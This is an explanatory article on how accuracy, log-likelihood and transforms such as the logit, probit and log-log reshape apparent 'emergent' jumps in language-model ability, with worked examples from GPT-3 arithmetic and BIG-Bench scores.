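# Logit, probit and other scoring transforms in apparent jumps in AI ability

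## Accuracy, log-likelihood and the transforms used to rescale them

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. For years, developers have improved them mainly by scaling them up, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody would have predicted by extending the trend of the smaller ones. On a chart, scores on a task stay near the bottom while the models grow a hundredfold or more, then rise sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suspected that the scoring produced much of this shape. The models might improve steadily, with all-or-nothing scoring hiding the improvement until it was nearly complete. The question is still open. *Agentic Large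 Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities as sudden, then describes the suddenness as contested one paragraph later. Many readers took emergence as evidence that nobody can forecast what a larger model will do, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recalls. This matters for safety because, if useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones can too.

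*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would have missed it. For a task posed in a prompt, this means that performance stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. The paper mostly measures scale by training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which models from three families (GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla) did no better than guessing at about 10²² FLOPs or below, and far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³. Another is Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which the largest GPT-3 model stayed at chance when its prompt held a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture was the cause and proposed a different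 one, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same broad design and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues do not treat the threshold as a fixed property of the ability, since better data or training can lower it. They also saw that the scoring might matter, and tried partial credit and cross-entropy loss on some of their own cases. Performance is "near random" only relative to a particular score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore defines an ability as the average, over a distribution of questions, of a scoring function applied to a series of models. Changing the questions, the scoring function or the models may change the shape of the curve.

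### From token probabilities to a mark

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The Apple models in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) have a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. To produce an answer, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

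The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has probability 0.36. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability, here −1.02 (all logarithms here are natural). The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, or 0.34 per token.

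A model's answer can be scored in several ways. Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target string and 0 otherwise, so an eight-digit sum with one wrong digit scores 0, the same as an entirely wrong answer. Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the tokens that must be changed, added or removed to turn the output into the target. For questions with listed options, the multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other option, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the same probabilities but also takes their sizes into account. It is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

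*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) runs benchmarks in three versions. In the first, the model writes free text and a program compares it with the reference answer. In the second, the model scores each listed option. In the third, it scores only the correct answer, and the result is that answer's log-likelihood. The third version needs the least compute because it takes a single pass through the network, whereas free text takes one pass per token. It gives no percentage correct, because the model doesn't select an answer.

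Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the network learns to predict ordinary text, and pretraining loss is its average cross-entropy per token on that text. Unlike task scores, this number tends to fall very regularly. For a model with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write it as a power law,

$$L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

which means that multiplying N by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor. With α = −0.1 the factor is 0.79, so each tenfold growth removes about a fifth of the loss that remains. Fits to real models usually add a constant floor, because text is never perfectly predictable. Progress towards the floor is slow: Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put the price of halving the loss above it at roughly ninety times the training compute.

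Nobody has fully explained why the loss follows a power law. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the popular suggestion is that it comes from power laws already present in the data, such as Zipf's law of word frequencies. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used an idea of this kind to calculate the exponent for the case where data is the bottleneck. They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. They derived the exponent from those two statistics alone, and it matched the curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on two text collections.

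*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also describes a rival picture, in which predicting text takes many separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and the importance of these skills follows a power law. Suppose the k-th skill has weight 1/k² and models acquire the skills in order. The remaining loss is then about 0.095 after ten skills, 0.010 after a hundred and 0.001 after a thousand. This is a clean power law, even though each skill is acquired suddenly. Zhao concludes that the aggregate loss can be smooth while individual rare abilities appear abruptly. A smooth loss curve alone is therefore weak evidence that every underlying ability grew smoothly.

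### Rescaling an average and scoring the outputs afresh

"Changing the metric" can mean two quite different operations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Rescaling applies a formula such as the logit to an already computed average, such as 40 per cent accuracy. The usual formulas rise whenever accuracy rises, so the models keep their order. They also add no information about the models, since reversing the formula gives back the original accuracy. If five models of increasing size all score 25 per cent on a test with four options, their logits are all −1.10, and the plot of score against model size is still flat.

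Rescoring goes back to the outputs and marks them by another rule, which can draw on information that never reached the first average. Take one question with four options. Model A gives the correct option 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Model B gives the correct option 0.45, but it gives 0.50 to one wrong option and 0.03 and 0.02 to the other two. On the multiple-choice grade A gets 1 and B gets 0. On log-likelihood B is ahead, −0.80 against −1.20, and on the Brier score too, 0.554 against 0.655. If every question on the test went this way, A would have 100 per cent and B nothing, and no rescaling of those two figures could put B in front. (Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who needs the right option picked wants A.)

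Measuring log-likelihood instead of accuracy can turn a flat line into a slope. Suppose four models of increasing size give the correct one-token answer probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4, but each gives some wrong token a higher probability. Under greedy decoding, all four score 0 on exact match, and the logit of 0 is minus infinity. Their log-likelihoods, however, rise from −6.9 to −4.6, −2.3 and −0.9. When a fifth, larger model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, exact match jumps to 1. Zhao describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold.

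Under sampling, however, the average exact match is the probability of the right answer, such as 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent or 10 per cent. A transform can spread these values out, but it cannot recover differences that the test was too short to detect. On a hundred questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent will score zero about nine times in ten.

A transform such as the logit is guaranteed to preserve the order of models only when it is applied to the final average. Transforming each question's success rate before averaging can reverse the order. Suppose one model succeeds 60 per cent of the time on each of two questions, while another succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time on the first and 15 per cent on the second. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 60 per cent to 57, but the second has the higher average logit, 2.59 to 0.41, because the logit gives much more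 weight to the gap between 60 and 99.9 per cent than to the gap between 15 and 60.

### Logit, probit and log-log

Suppose a model has some ability that nobody observes directly, and that its success rate p climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the ability grows. Statisticians call the curve they choose for this the link function. Having chosen one, they can read it backwards, from success rate to ability. The three transforms below do that for three different curves:

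$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{probit}(p) = \Phi^{-1}(p), \qquad \text{log-log}(p) = -\log(-\log p).$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. In the probit, Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal (bell) curve to the left of x, so the probit of p is the point with a share p of the area to its left. The log-log transform stretches high success rates much more than low ones, but it has no equally simple interpretation.

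The probit got its name from research on pest control. Bliss (1935), an entomologist, gives the example of forty beetles exposed to a known concentration of fumigant, of which 38 die. As an area under the normal curve, that 95 per cent corresponds to a point 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. This method assumes that beetles differ in tolerance, that their tolerances follow a normal curve, and that a dose kills every beetle whose tolerance it exceeds. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark, with questions in place of beetles and the model's ability in place of the dose. A probit scale of ability therefore makes sense if the difficulties of the questions follow a normal curve.

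Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, traces the probit method back to Gustav Fechner's experiments on the perception of weight, published in 1860, and credits Bliss with introducing the word "probit" in 1934. Ten years later Joseph Berkson, chief statistician at the Mayo Clinic, proposed using the logistic curve instead. He named its inverse the logit, on the model of Bliss's probit, in a footnote that *"Logit", "Lod" and Log-Odds* reproduces. Colleagues mocked the name and, more seriously, objected that the logistic curve had no basis in a natural distribution of tolerances, whereas the probit was based on the normal distribution. Cramer finds it surprising, in retrospect, that people cared so much about this "somewhat ideological" point.

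Cramer notes that the logit and probit curves almost coincide between success rates of about 30 and 70 per cent, once their widths are adjusted. In that range, a score in logits is about 1.6 times the same score in probits. The ratio rises towards either extreme, reaching 1.7 at 90 per cent, 2.0 at 99 and 2.2 at 99.9. Scores fall near the extremes when an ability has barely appeared or a benchmark is nearly solved, so the old dispute over which curve has a justification matters more for AI scores than it did for experiments on beetles.

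The log-log transform enters through the power law. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks directly to training compute C with the formula

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad -\log(-\log Q) = \alpha\log C - \log A.$$

On a log-log scale, accuracy is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Their grounds are empirical, since a plain power law for Q could bend only one way, while the observed curves bend upward at low compute and downward at high compute. Fogelson and colleagues derive the same shape by extending an argument about tokens from Schaeffer and colleagues. If the loss per token, L, falls as a power of compute, and a correct answer needs T tokens to be right independently of one another, the probability of a correct answer is e raised to the power −LT. Plotted against log compute, this probability follows an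 S-curve called the Gompertz function, which the log-log transform straightens. The independence is an idealisation, and a benchmark also averages over questions of very different difficulty. Even so, the log-log scale has some mechanism behind it, which the logit lacks as people usually apply it to benchmark scores.

The table works all three through for seven success rates. Each "step" column gives the distance from the row above, computed before rounding.

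| Success rate | Logit | Step | Probit | Step | Log-log | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | | −3.09 | | −1.93 | |
| 1% | −4.60 | 2.31 | −2.33 | 0.76 | −1.53 | 0.41 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 2.40 | −1.28 | 1.04 | −0.83 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.40 | 2.33 | 1.04 | 4.60 | 2.35 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.31 | 3.09 | 0.76 | 6.91 | 2.31 |

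Suppose four successive models score 50, 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent. Raw accuracy rises by 40, 9 and 0.9 points, so progress seems to have almost stopped. The logit rises by 2.20, 2.40 and 2.31, which looks steady, and the probit by 1.28, 1.04 and 0.76, which looks like a slowdown. Near 100 per cent, the logit is almost exactly minus the natural logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold cut in errors adds about 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. The probit is based on the normal curve, whose tail thins out faster and faster, so each further tenfold cut adds less.

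The lower half of the table is more relevant to the dispute about emergence. Scores of 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent produce the classic chart, flat and then steep, with raw gains of 0.9, 9 and 40 percentage points. On the logit scale they lie nearly on a straight line. Rescaling therefore removes the jump without anyone re-examining the outputs, provided the first two scores were measured precisely enough to tell them apart. On the log-log scale the steps are 0.41, 0.69 and 1.20, so improvement accelerates across the same models.

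Conversely, a series that climbs in steps of one log-log unit from −2 has success rates of 0.06, 6.6, 37, 69 and 87 per cent. Its logit steps are 4.7, 2.1, 1.4 and 1.1. An analyst who plotted the series in logits would report sharp deceleration, although the growth is regular with log compute under Krajewski and colleagues' formula.

### The correction for guessing

All three transforms take 0 as the bottom of the scale, but on a test with four options a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues therefore apply a chance correction to multiple-choice tasks before fitting anything:

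$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

A score at chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)Q_random, and solving for k gives the formula. Real models can also have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and knows nothing more, will score 50 per cent, which the formula converts to one third, even though the model doesn't fully know any of the answers. Krajewski and colleagues estimate Q_random by training ten very small models and averaging their scores, rather than using one divided by the number of options.

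Correcting for guessing can change whether a trend looks steady, even when the link function stays the same. On a four-option test, raw scores of 30, 40 and 50 per cent have logits that rise by 0.44 and then 0.41, which is nearly even. After the correction, the scores are 6.7, 20 and 33 per cent, and the logits rise by 1.25 and then 0.69.

Correcting accuracy for chance and then taking the logit magnifies noise when scores are close to chance. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, the standard error of a score near 25 per cent is about 1.4 points, so scores of 26 and 28 per cent could easily come from equally good models. After correction they become 1.3 and 4 per cent, and their logits differ by more than one unit. A model that scores slightly below chance gets a negative corrected score, which has no logit. Krajewski and colleagues fit their formula only to runs at least five points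 above chance, because the weakest results varied too much. That is sensible for a forecast, but it leaves out the part of the curve that arguments about emergence are mostly about.

### Equal steps

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30.

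Describing progress as "steady", "slowing" or "accelerating" compares the sizes of steps, so it requires a scale on which those sizes are meaningful, whereas "better than" requires only an order. Measurement theorists have worked out conditions under which test scores can provide such a scale, but applying a logit to the scores is not enough to meet them. Benchmarks are rarely shown to meet these conditions. Fogelson and colleagues observe that researchers tend to pick a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring that the distances between scores mean anything in particular.

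*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) uses real scores to show that the choice of transform can determine whether a harder test appears to widen the gaps between models. Costa took six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and fitted a line from the old scores to the new. A slope of 1 would mean that the harder test lowers every model's score by the same amount, leaving the gaps unchanged. The slope was 0.976 in logits and 1.043 in probits, so on those scales the change of test looks like a uniform shift. It was 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the scores, so on those scales the newer test widens the gaps. Costa does not conclude from this that logit and probit are the right scales. Both suit a score that has a floor and a ceiling, but that does not make either uniquely correct, and the two tests differ in content,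 answer options and the reasoning they demand. The sample is also very small. The 95 per cent interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, and six models are enough to reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 0.25 or more.

The choice of transform can reverse a conclusion. Fogelson and colleagues ask whether cheap models will catch up with the most expensive ones, and they prove that on any score with a ceiling the gap must eventually close, provided scores rise smoothly with compute and the compute behind both keeps growing exponentially. Accuracy has a ceiling, but the logarithm of one over the error rate, which counts the "nines" of reliability, does not. Suppose the expensive model goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent while the cheap one goes from 90 to 99. The lead shrinks from 9 points to 0.9 in accuracy but stays at one in nines. Fogelson and colleagues would choose between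 the two measures according to what the user values. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours cares about accuracy within that stretch, and will notice less and less difference between the models. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate will keep seeing gains from the more expensive one.

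## GPT-3's arithmetic under exact match and under token edit distance

In 2020, OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on sums and products of two random whole numbers. Each prompt contained fifty solved problems followed by a new one, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. Each test had 2,000 problems, so each right answer added 0.05 percentage points to the score.

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
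|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 1.35% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.05% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 0.05% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0% | 0% | 2.85% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.15% | 0% | 4.25% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.15% | 0% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.40% | 0.05% | 7.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% | 29.2% |

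On four-digit addition, none of the seven smallest GPT-3 models gets more than eight of 2,000 sums right, although they span a hundredfold range in size. The largest model gets a quarter of them right. Wei and colleagues therefore list three-digit addition and subtraction as an ability that emerges at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions as one that emerges at 175 billion. On an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, GPT-3's performance jumped at 13 billion parameters, while that of Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion.

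Wei and colleagues also warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because they saw similar jumps on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a label. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested it on GPT-3.

### From the loss on one token to the whole answer

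The formula starts from the power law for loss per token, L(N) = (N/c)^α with α negative. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance of getting one token right:

$$p(N) = e^{-L(N)}.$$

Suppose the answer has T tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all T, so the expected accuracy is

$$A(N) \approx p^{T} = e^{-T\,L(N)}.$$

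For token edit distance, each of the T tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected number of corrections is

$$D(N) \approx T(1-p) = T\left(1 - e^{-L(N)}\right).$$

Strictly speaking, this is a minimum, because an output that is too long or too short also needs deletions or additions. Schaeffer and colleagues leave these out because they have no model of how often such edits are needed.

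Accuracy is therefore p to the power T, while edit distance is the error rate per token multiplied by T. If p improves from 0.5 to 0.6 on a five-token answer, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 2, but accuracy rises from 3.1 to 7.8 per cent, a factor of about 2.5.

The next table follows an imaginary family of models whose loss halves with each tenfold growth in size, again with five-token answers.

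| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance per token | Accuracy | Logit | Log-log | Expected edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20.2% | 0.03% | −8.00 | −2.08 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 44.9% | 1.8% | −3.98 | −1.39 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67.0% | 13.5% | −1.85 | −0.69 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 36.8% | −0.54 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
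| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 77.9% | 1.26 | 1.39 | 0.24 |

Raw accuracy rises by 1.8 points, then 11.7, 23.3, 23.9 and 17.2, so its chart looks flat at first and then climbs steeply. The logit gains shrink at every step, from 4.0 to 2.1, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8. Edit distance improves smoothly but by unequal amounts, with the first tenfold increase in scale removing 1.24 errors per answer and the last only 0.23. Only the log-log transform gives equal steps, of 0.69 each.

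The constant steps follow from the formula and don't depend on the numbers chosen. Taking the logarithm of A(N) and changing the sign gives

$$-\log A = T\,(N/c)^{\alpha}.$$

Doing the same again gives

$$-\log(-\log A) = -\alpha \log N + \alpha \log c - \log T.$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in log N, with slope −α, which is positive because α is negative. The length of the answer appears only in the last term, so a longer answer shifts the line down without changing its slope. In the imaginary family, doubling the length lowers the line by log 2, or 0.69, and making the model ten times as large raises it by the same amount. Reaching the same accuracy on a ten-token answer as on a five-token answer therefore takes a model ten times as large.

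Only the log-log transform, or a rescaled and shifted version of it, makes the model a straight line in log N. Suppose some transform g also does this, so that g(A) = a log N + b. Solving the equation above for log N and substituting it shows that g(A) is the log-log of A, multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. This holds over the whole scale because A takes every value between 0 and 1 as N grows. Logit, probit and raw accuracy don't have this form, so they all give curves when plotted against log N.

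The proof requires the loss to fall to zero. If the loss had a constant floor E, accuracy could never exceed e^(−TE), and the log-log line would level off. A floor of zero is at least plausible for arithmetic, because a sum has only one right answer.

### Four models, two tasks and larger tests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, including InstructGPT, which was trained further to follow instructions. In March 2023 OpenAI sold access to four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers sorted the results by the length of the correct answer, from 1 to 5, and ran the models at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and temperature 1 (ordinary sampling). The formula strictly fits only sampling, because under greedy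 decoding a model may write a correct token either every time or never, even if it gives that token a probability of 0.4.

On exact match, both tasks showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the curves rose gradually. Roughly as predicted, each extra token cut accuracy by about the same factor, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

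Schaeffer and colleagues also made the tests larger. The smallest score above zero is 1 divided by the number of problems, which they call the resolution of the test. The smallest model in the imaginary family has a true accuracy of 0.03 per cent. On 1,000 problems it would get none right about seven times in ten, and it would need roughly 9,000 problems to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one right. A flat line at zero can therefore reflect the size of the test as much as the ability of the models. With additional problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance on both tasks, even on exact match. Edit distance needs far fewer problems because every token of every answer contributes to it and the quantity being measured isn't tiny.

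A score above zero can still be very imprecise. In the 2020 tests of four-digit addition, the 6.7-billion-parameter model got three sums right and the 13-billion-parameter model got eight. With counts that small, chance alone could explain the difference.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps by changing only the scoring. They trained small image-recognition networks of increasing size, whose accuracy on handwritten digits improved smoothly. Then they gave credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. As the groups grew from one image to five, the curve steepened until it resembled a published emergent ability. This shows that harsh scoring is enough to create a jump, but whether it did so for GPT-3 depends on how well the formula fits GPT-3.

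### How well the formula fits

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the charts. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that Schaeffer and colleagues say their formula "qualitatively" matches the results but give no error bounds or statistical test. They find some of the edit-distance curves irregular. They also point out that the chart of the larger tests has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 look modest. In practice that gain is large, whichever axis is used. The logarithmic chart does show that the small models' scores were above zero and rising, so there was a trend to extrapolate.

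The experiment also has no data point between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, because OpenAI did not offer the 13-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues placed the jump in three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters. With only four points, a smooth-looking line will fit almost any rising set of scores.

The 2020 scores have eight sizes and allow a stricter check. If the formula held, three-digit addition would follow a straight line on the log-log scale, and it does nothing of the kind. Across the six smallest models, the log-log score rises by about 0.18 for each tenfold growth in size. From 6.7 billion parameters upward it rises by about 2.2. A straight line through the six smallest models gives less than 3 per cent for the largest, which in fact scored 80.4. The same exercise on two-digit multiplication comes closer, with 12 per cent against an actual 29.2. (The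 prompts held fifty examples rather than two, so none of this contradicts the curves that Schaeffer and colleagues measured.)

Extending the steep part of the three-digit line down to 1.3 billion parameters implies an accuracy below one in a billion, but that model got eleven out of 2,000 sums right. The small models do much better than the formula predicts. Perhaps they could solve a few easy sums, or perhaps they guessed well. A model that gets the first digit of a three-digit total right and guesses the other two will succeed about once in a hundred tries. In either case, their scores, though above chance, may owe little to the method that lets the largest model add reliably, so they would be a poor guide to when that method appears. Another possibility is that the trend really does break. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a rival theory by Ethan Caballero and others that the power law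 itself changes slope at certain sizes, and they accept that some emergent abilities might arise that way.

The formula can be badly wrong when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose answers are five tokens long, and a model has a loss of 0.05 per token on half the problems and 1.55 on the other half. The average loss is 0.8, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 1.8 per cent. The true accuracy is 39 per cent, nearly all of it from the easy half. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge taking a shortcut that "would make most mathematicians cry". In their appendix, they replace the average accuracy with the exponential of an average logarithm.

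They also acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but defend the assumption by saying that the resulting curves look right. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of tokens right in five-token answers. If the errors are independent, it gets 33 per cent of answers entirely right. If errors always come together, so that each answer is either perfect or wrong throughout, it gets 80 per cent entirely right. If every answer contains exactly one wrong token, it gets none entirely right. The expected edit distance is 1 in all three cases, so a forecaster who predicted it perfectly would still need to know how errors cluster to predict the exact-match score.

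Digit errors cluster in addition problems because of carrying. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, but someone who never carries will write 9614, so a single mistake makes two digits wrong.

### What partial credit measures

Berti and colleagues use the same sum to question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. An output of 2724 is one edit from the right answer but 7,000 too low. Conversely, if the right answer is 10000 and a model writes 9999, it misses by one but needs five edits if each digit is a token. Token edit distance measures how much of the text is right, so a small distance doesn't mean the number is nearly right.

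A token can contain several digits, although Schaeffer and colleagues explain their formula with an example in which each token is one digit. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numbers of seven to nine digits, which those models split into three tokens each. They would split a five-digit total into two. GPT-3 has an older tokenizer, but it also groups digits. With two tokens instead of five, the formula gives a much gentler curve, so the number of tokens that must all be correct explains less of the observed steepness.

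Still, there is some basis for giving credit digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for different digit positions in several language models, even those whose tokens hold several digits. If the hundreds and the units depend on partly separate pathways, the number of correct digits gives some indication of how much of the process works. The thresholds have also moved a long way since GPT-3. The models in the study with seven to nine billion parameters scored between 98.5 and 100 per cent on simple addition, without any special training in arithmetic.

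A different objection is that the smooth curve is real but doesn't matter. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, has argued that for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer counts, as Quanta Magazine (2024) reported. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei sets out the case against hard metrics, including the point that one failed step ruins a multi-step calculation, but he does not think it debunks emergence. Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that metrics such as exact match are "very harsh judges". Both can be right, because a bill with one wrong digit is no use to a customer, but a researcher who wants to know whether a somewhat larger model will get it right needs to know that only one digit was wrong.

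*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, compares apparent jumps in AI ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply near the end. The post accepts the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues for many published jumps but denies that all emergence is a mirage, because real tasks, especially reasoning, often require a long chain of successful steps. Nobody may know what those steps are until someone has solved the task. A developer could therefore predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

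The formula also leaves out the effect of reasoning before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several models on long calculations, requiring the first 15 significant digits to match exactly. GPT-5 got 14.2 per cent of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8 per cent when it could reason at length before answering. The number of parameters was the same both times. Reasoning adds many tokens, which would sharply lower accuracy if each had to be right, but the test marks only the final answer, and the working makes that answer's tokens easier to get right. How much a model may write before it answers can therefore matter more than a large difference in size.

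### Smooth afterwards, predictable beforehand

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the edit-distance curves as smooth, continuous and predictable. The experiment supports the first two words better than the third. They rescored models that already existed, and did not use the small ones to forecast the largest. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine: the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". (Later researchers did try forecasting accuracy from small models, with the same kind of curve.)

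The whole argument depends on a scaling law, but according to slides from a Stanford University course (2026), it is unclear whether the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. The well-established law describes average loss on ordinary text, which, as Zhao pointed out, can stay smooth while rare abilities appear abruptly. Sharp transitions are also common in mathematics, according to the slides. For example, when random links are added between points, groups in which every point is linked to every other appear quite suddenly, and this transition is real even though the number of links grows smoothly.

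Despite their paper's title, Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. In the May 2023 preprint, they concluded from their formula that emergent abilities "are created by" the choice of metric. They softened this in the final version to say that the choice of metric can explain the observed emergence without a fundamental change in the models, although the heading above the passage still has "created by". They could not query several of the models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, and for BIG-Bench they had to rely largely on published results. They also allow that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement of a model's answers also has a threshold.

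## BIG-Bench's sudden gains under partial-credit and probability scores

Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench to study models they could not query. BIG-Bench is a benchmark of 204 tasks on subjects including linguistics, chess, biology and social bias. Volunteers from across the field wrote the tasks, and Srivastava and colleagues released them in 2022 with scores for models of many sizes. BIG-Bench is also the largest source of reported jumps. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 of its tasks, compared with 51 subjects from MMLU.

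### Measuring a breakthrough

Srivastava and colleagues proposed two measures, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. Linearity is high when scores rise by even steps from each model to the next larger one. Breakthroughness is high when one or two steps supply most of the rise. Both start from the overall gain,

$$I = s\,(\max y - \min y),$$

where the y's are the scores in order of model size, and s is +1 if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score and −1 if it comes from a smaller one. The measures then divide the gain by a typical step:

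$$L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues use B under the name "emergence score". A single huge step greatly raises the mean of the squared steps but barely changes their median, so it lowers L and raises B. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70, with a median of 10, so the emergence score is 85/10, or 8.5, while linearity L is 2.1. A rise from 5 to 90 in three equal steps would score 3 on both measures.

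The emergence score does not depend on where the largest step falls or how far apart the models are in size. Models that score 5, 75, 85 and 90 per cent get 8.5, the same as models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, although the first set improves early and then levels off, which would not normally be called emergence. The emergence score also changes with the scale. For 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, it falls to 6.3 in logits and rises to 9.3 on the log-log scale.

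The emergence score is high mainly when the weaker models' scores barely differ. In GPT-3's 2020 results on four-digit addition, seven models stay below half a per cent and the largest gets 25.5 per cent, which gives an emergence score of 510. On two-digit addition the same models go from 2 to 100 per cent, but the emergence score is only 33 because the small models already differ by a few points. Exact match often keeps weak models' scores close together, since they get almost nothing right. On multiple-choice tests, weak models' scores vary around chance, and this variation lowers the emergence score.

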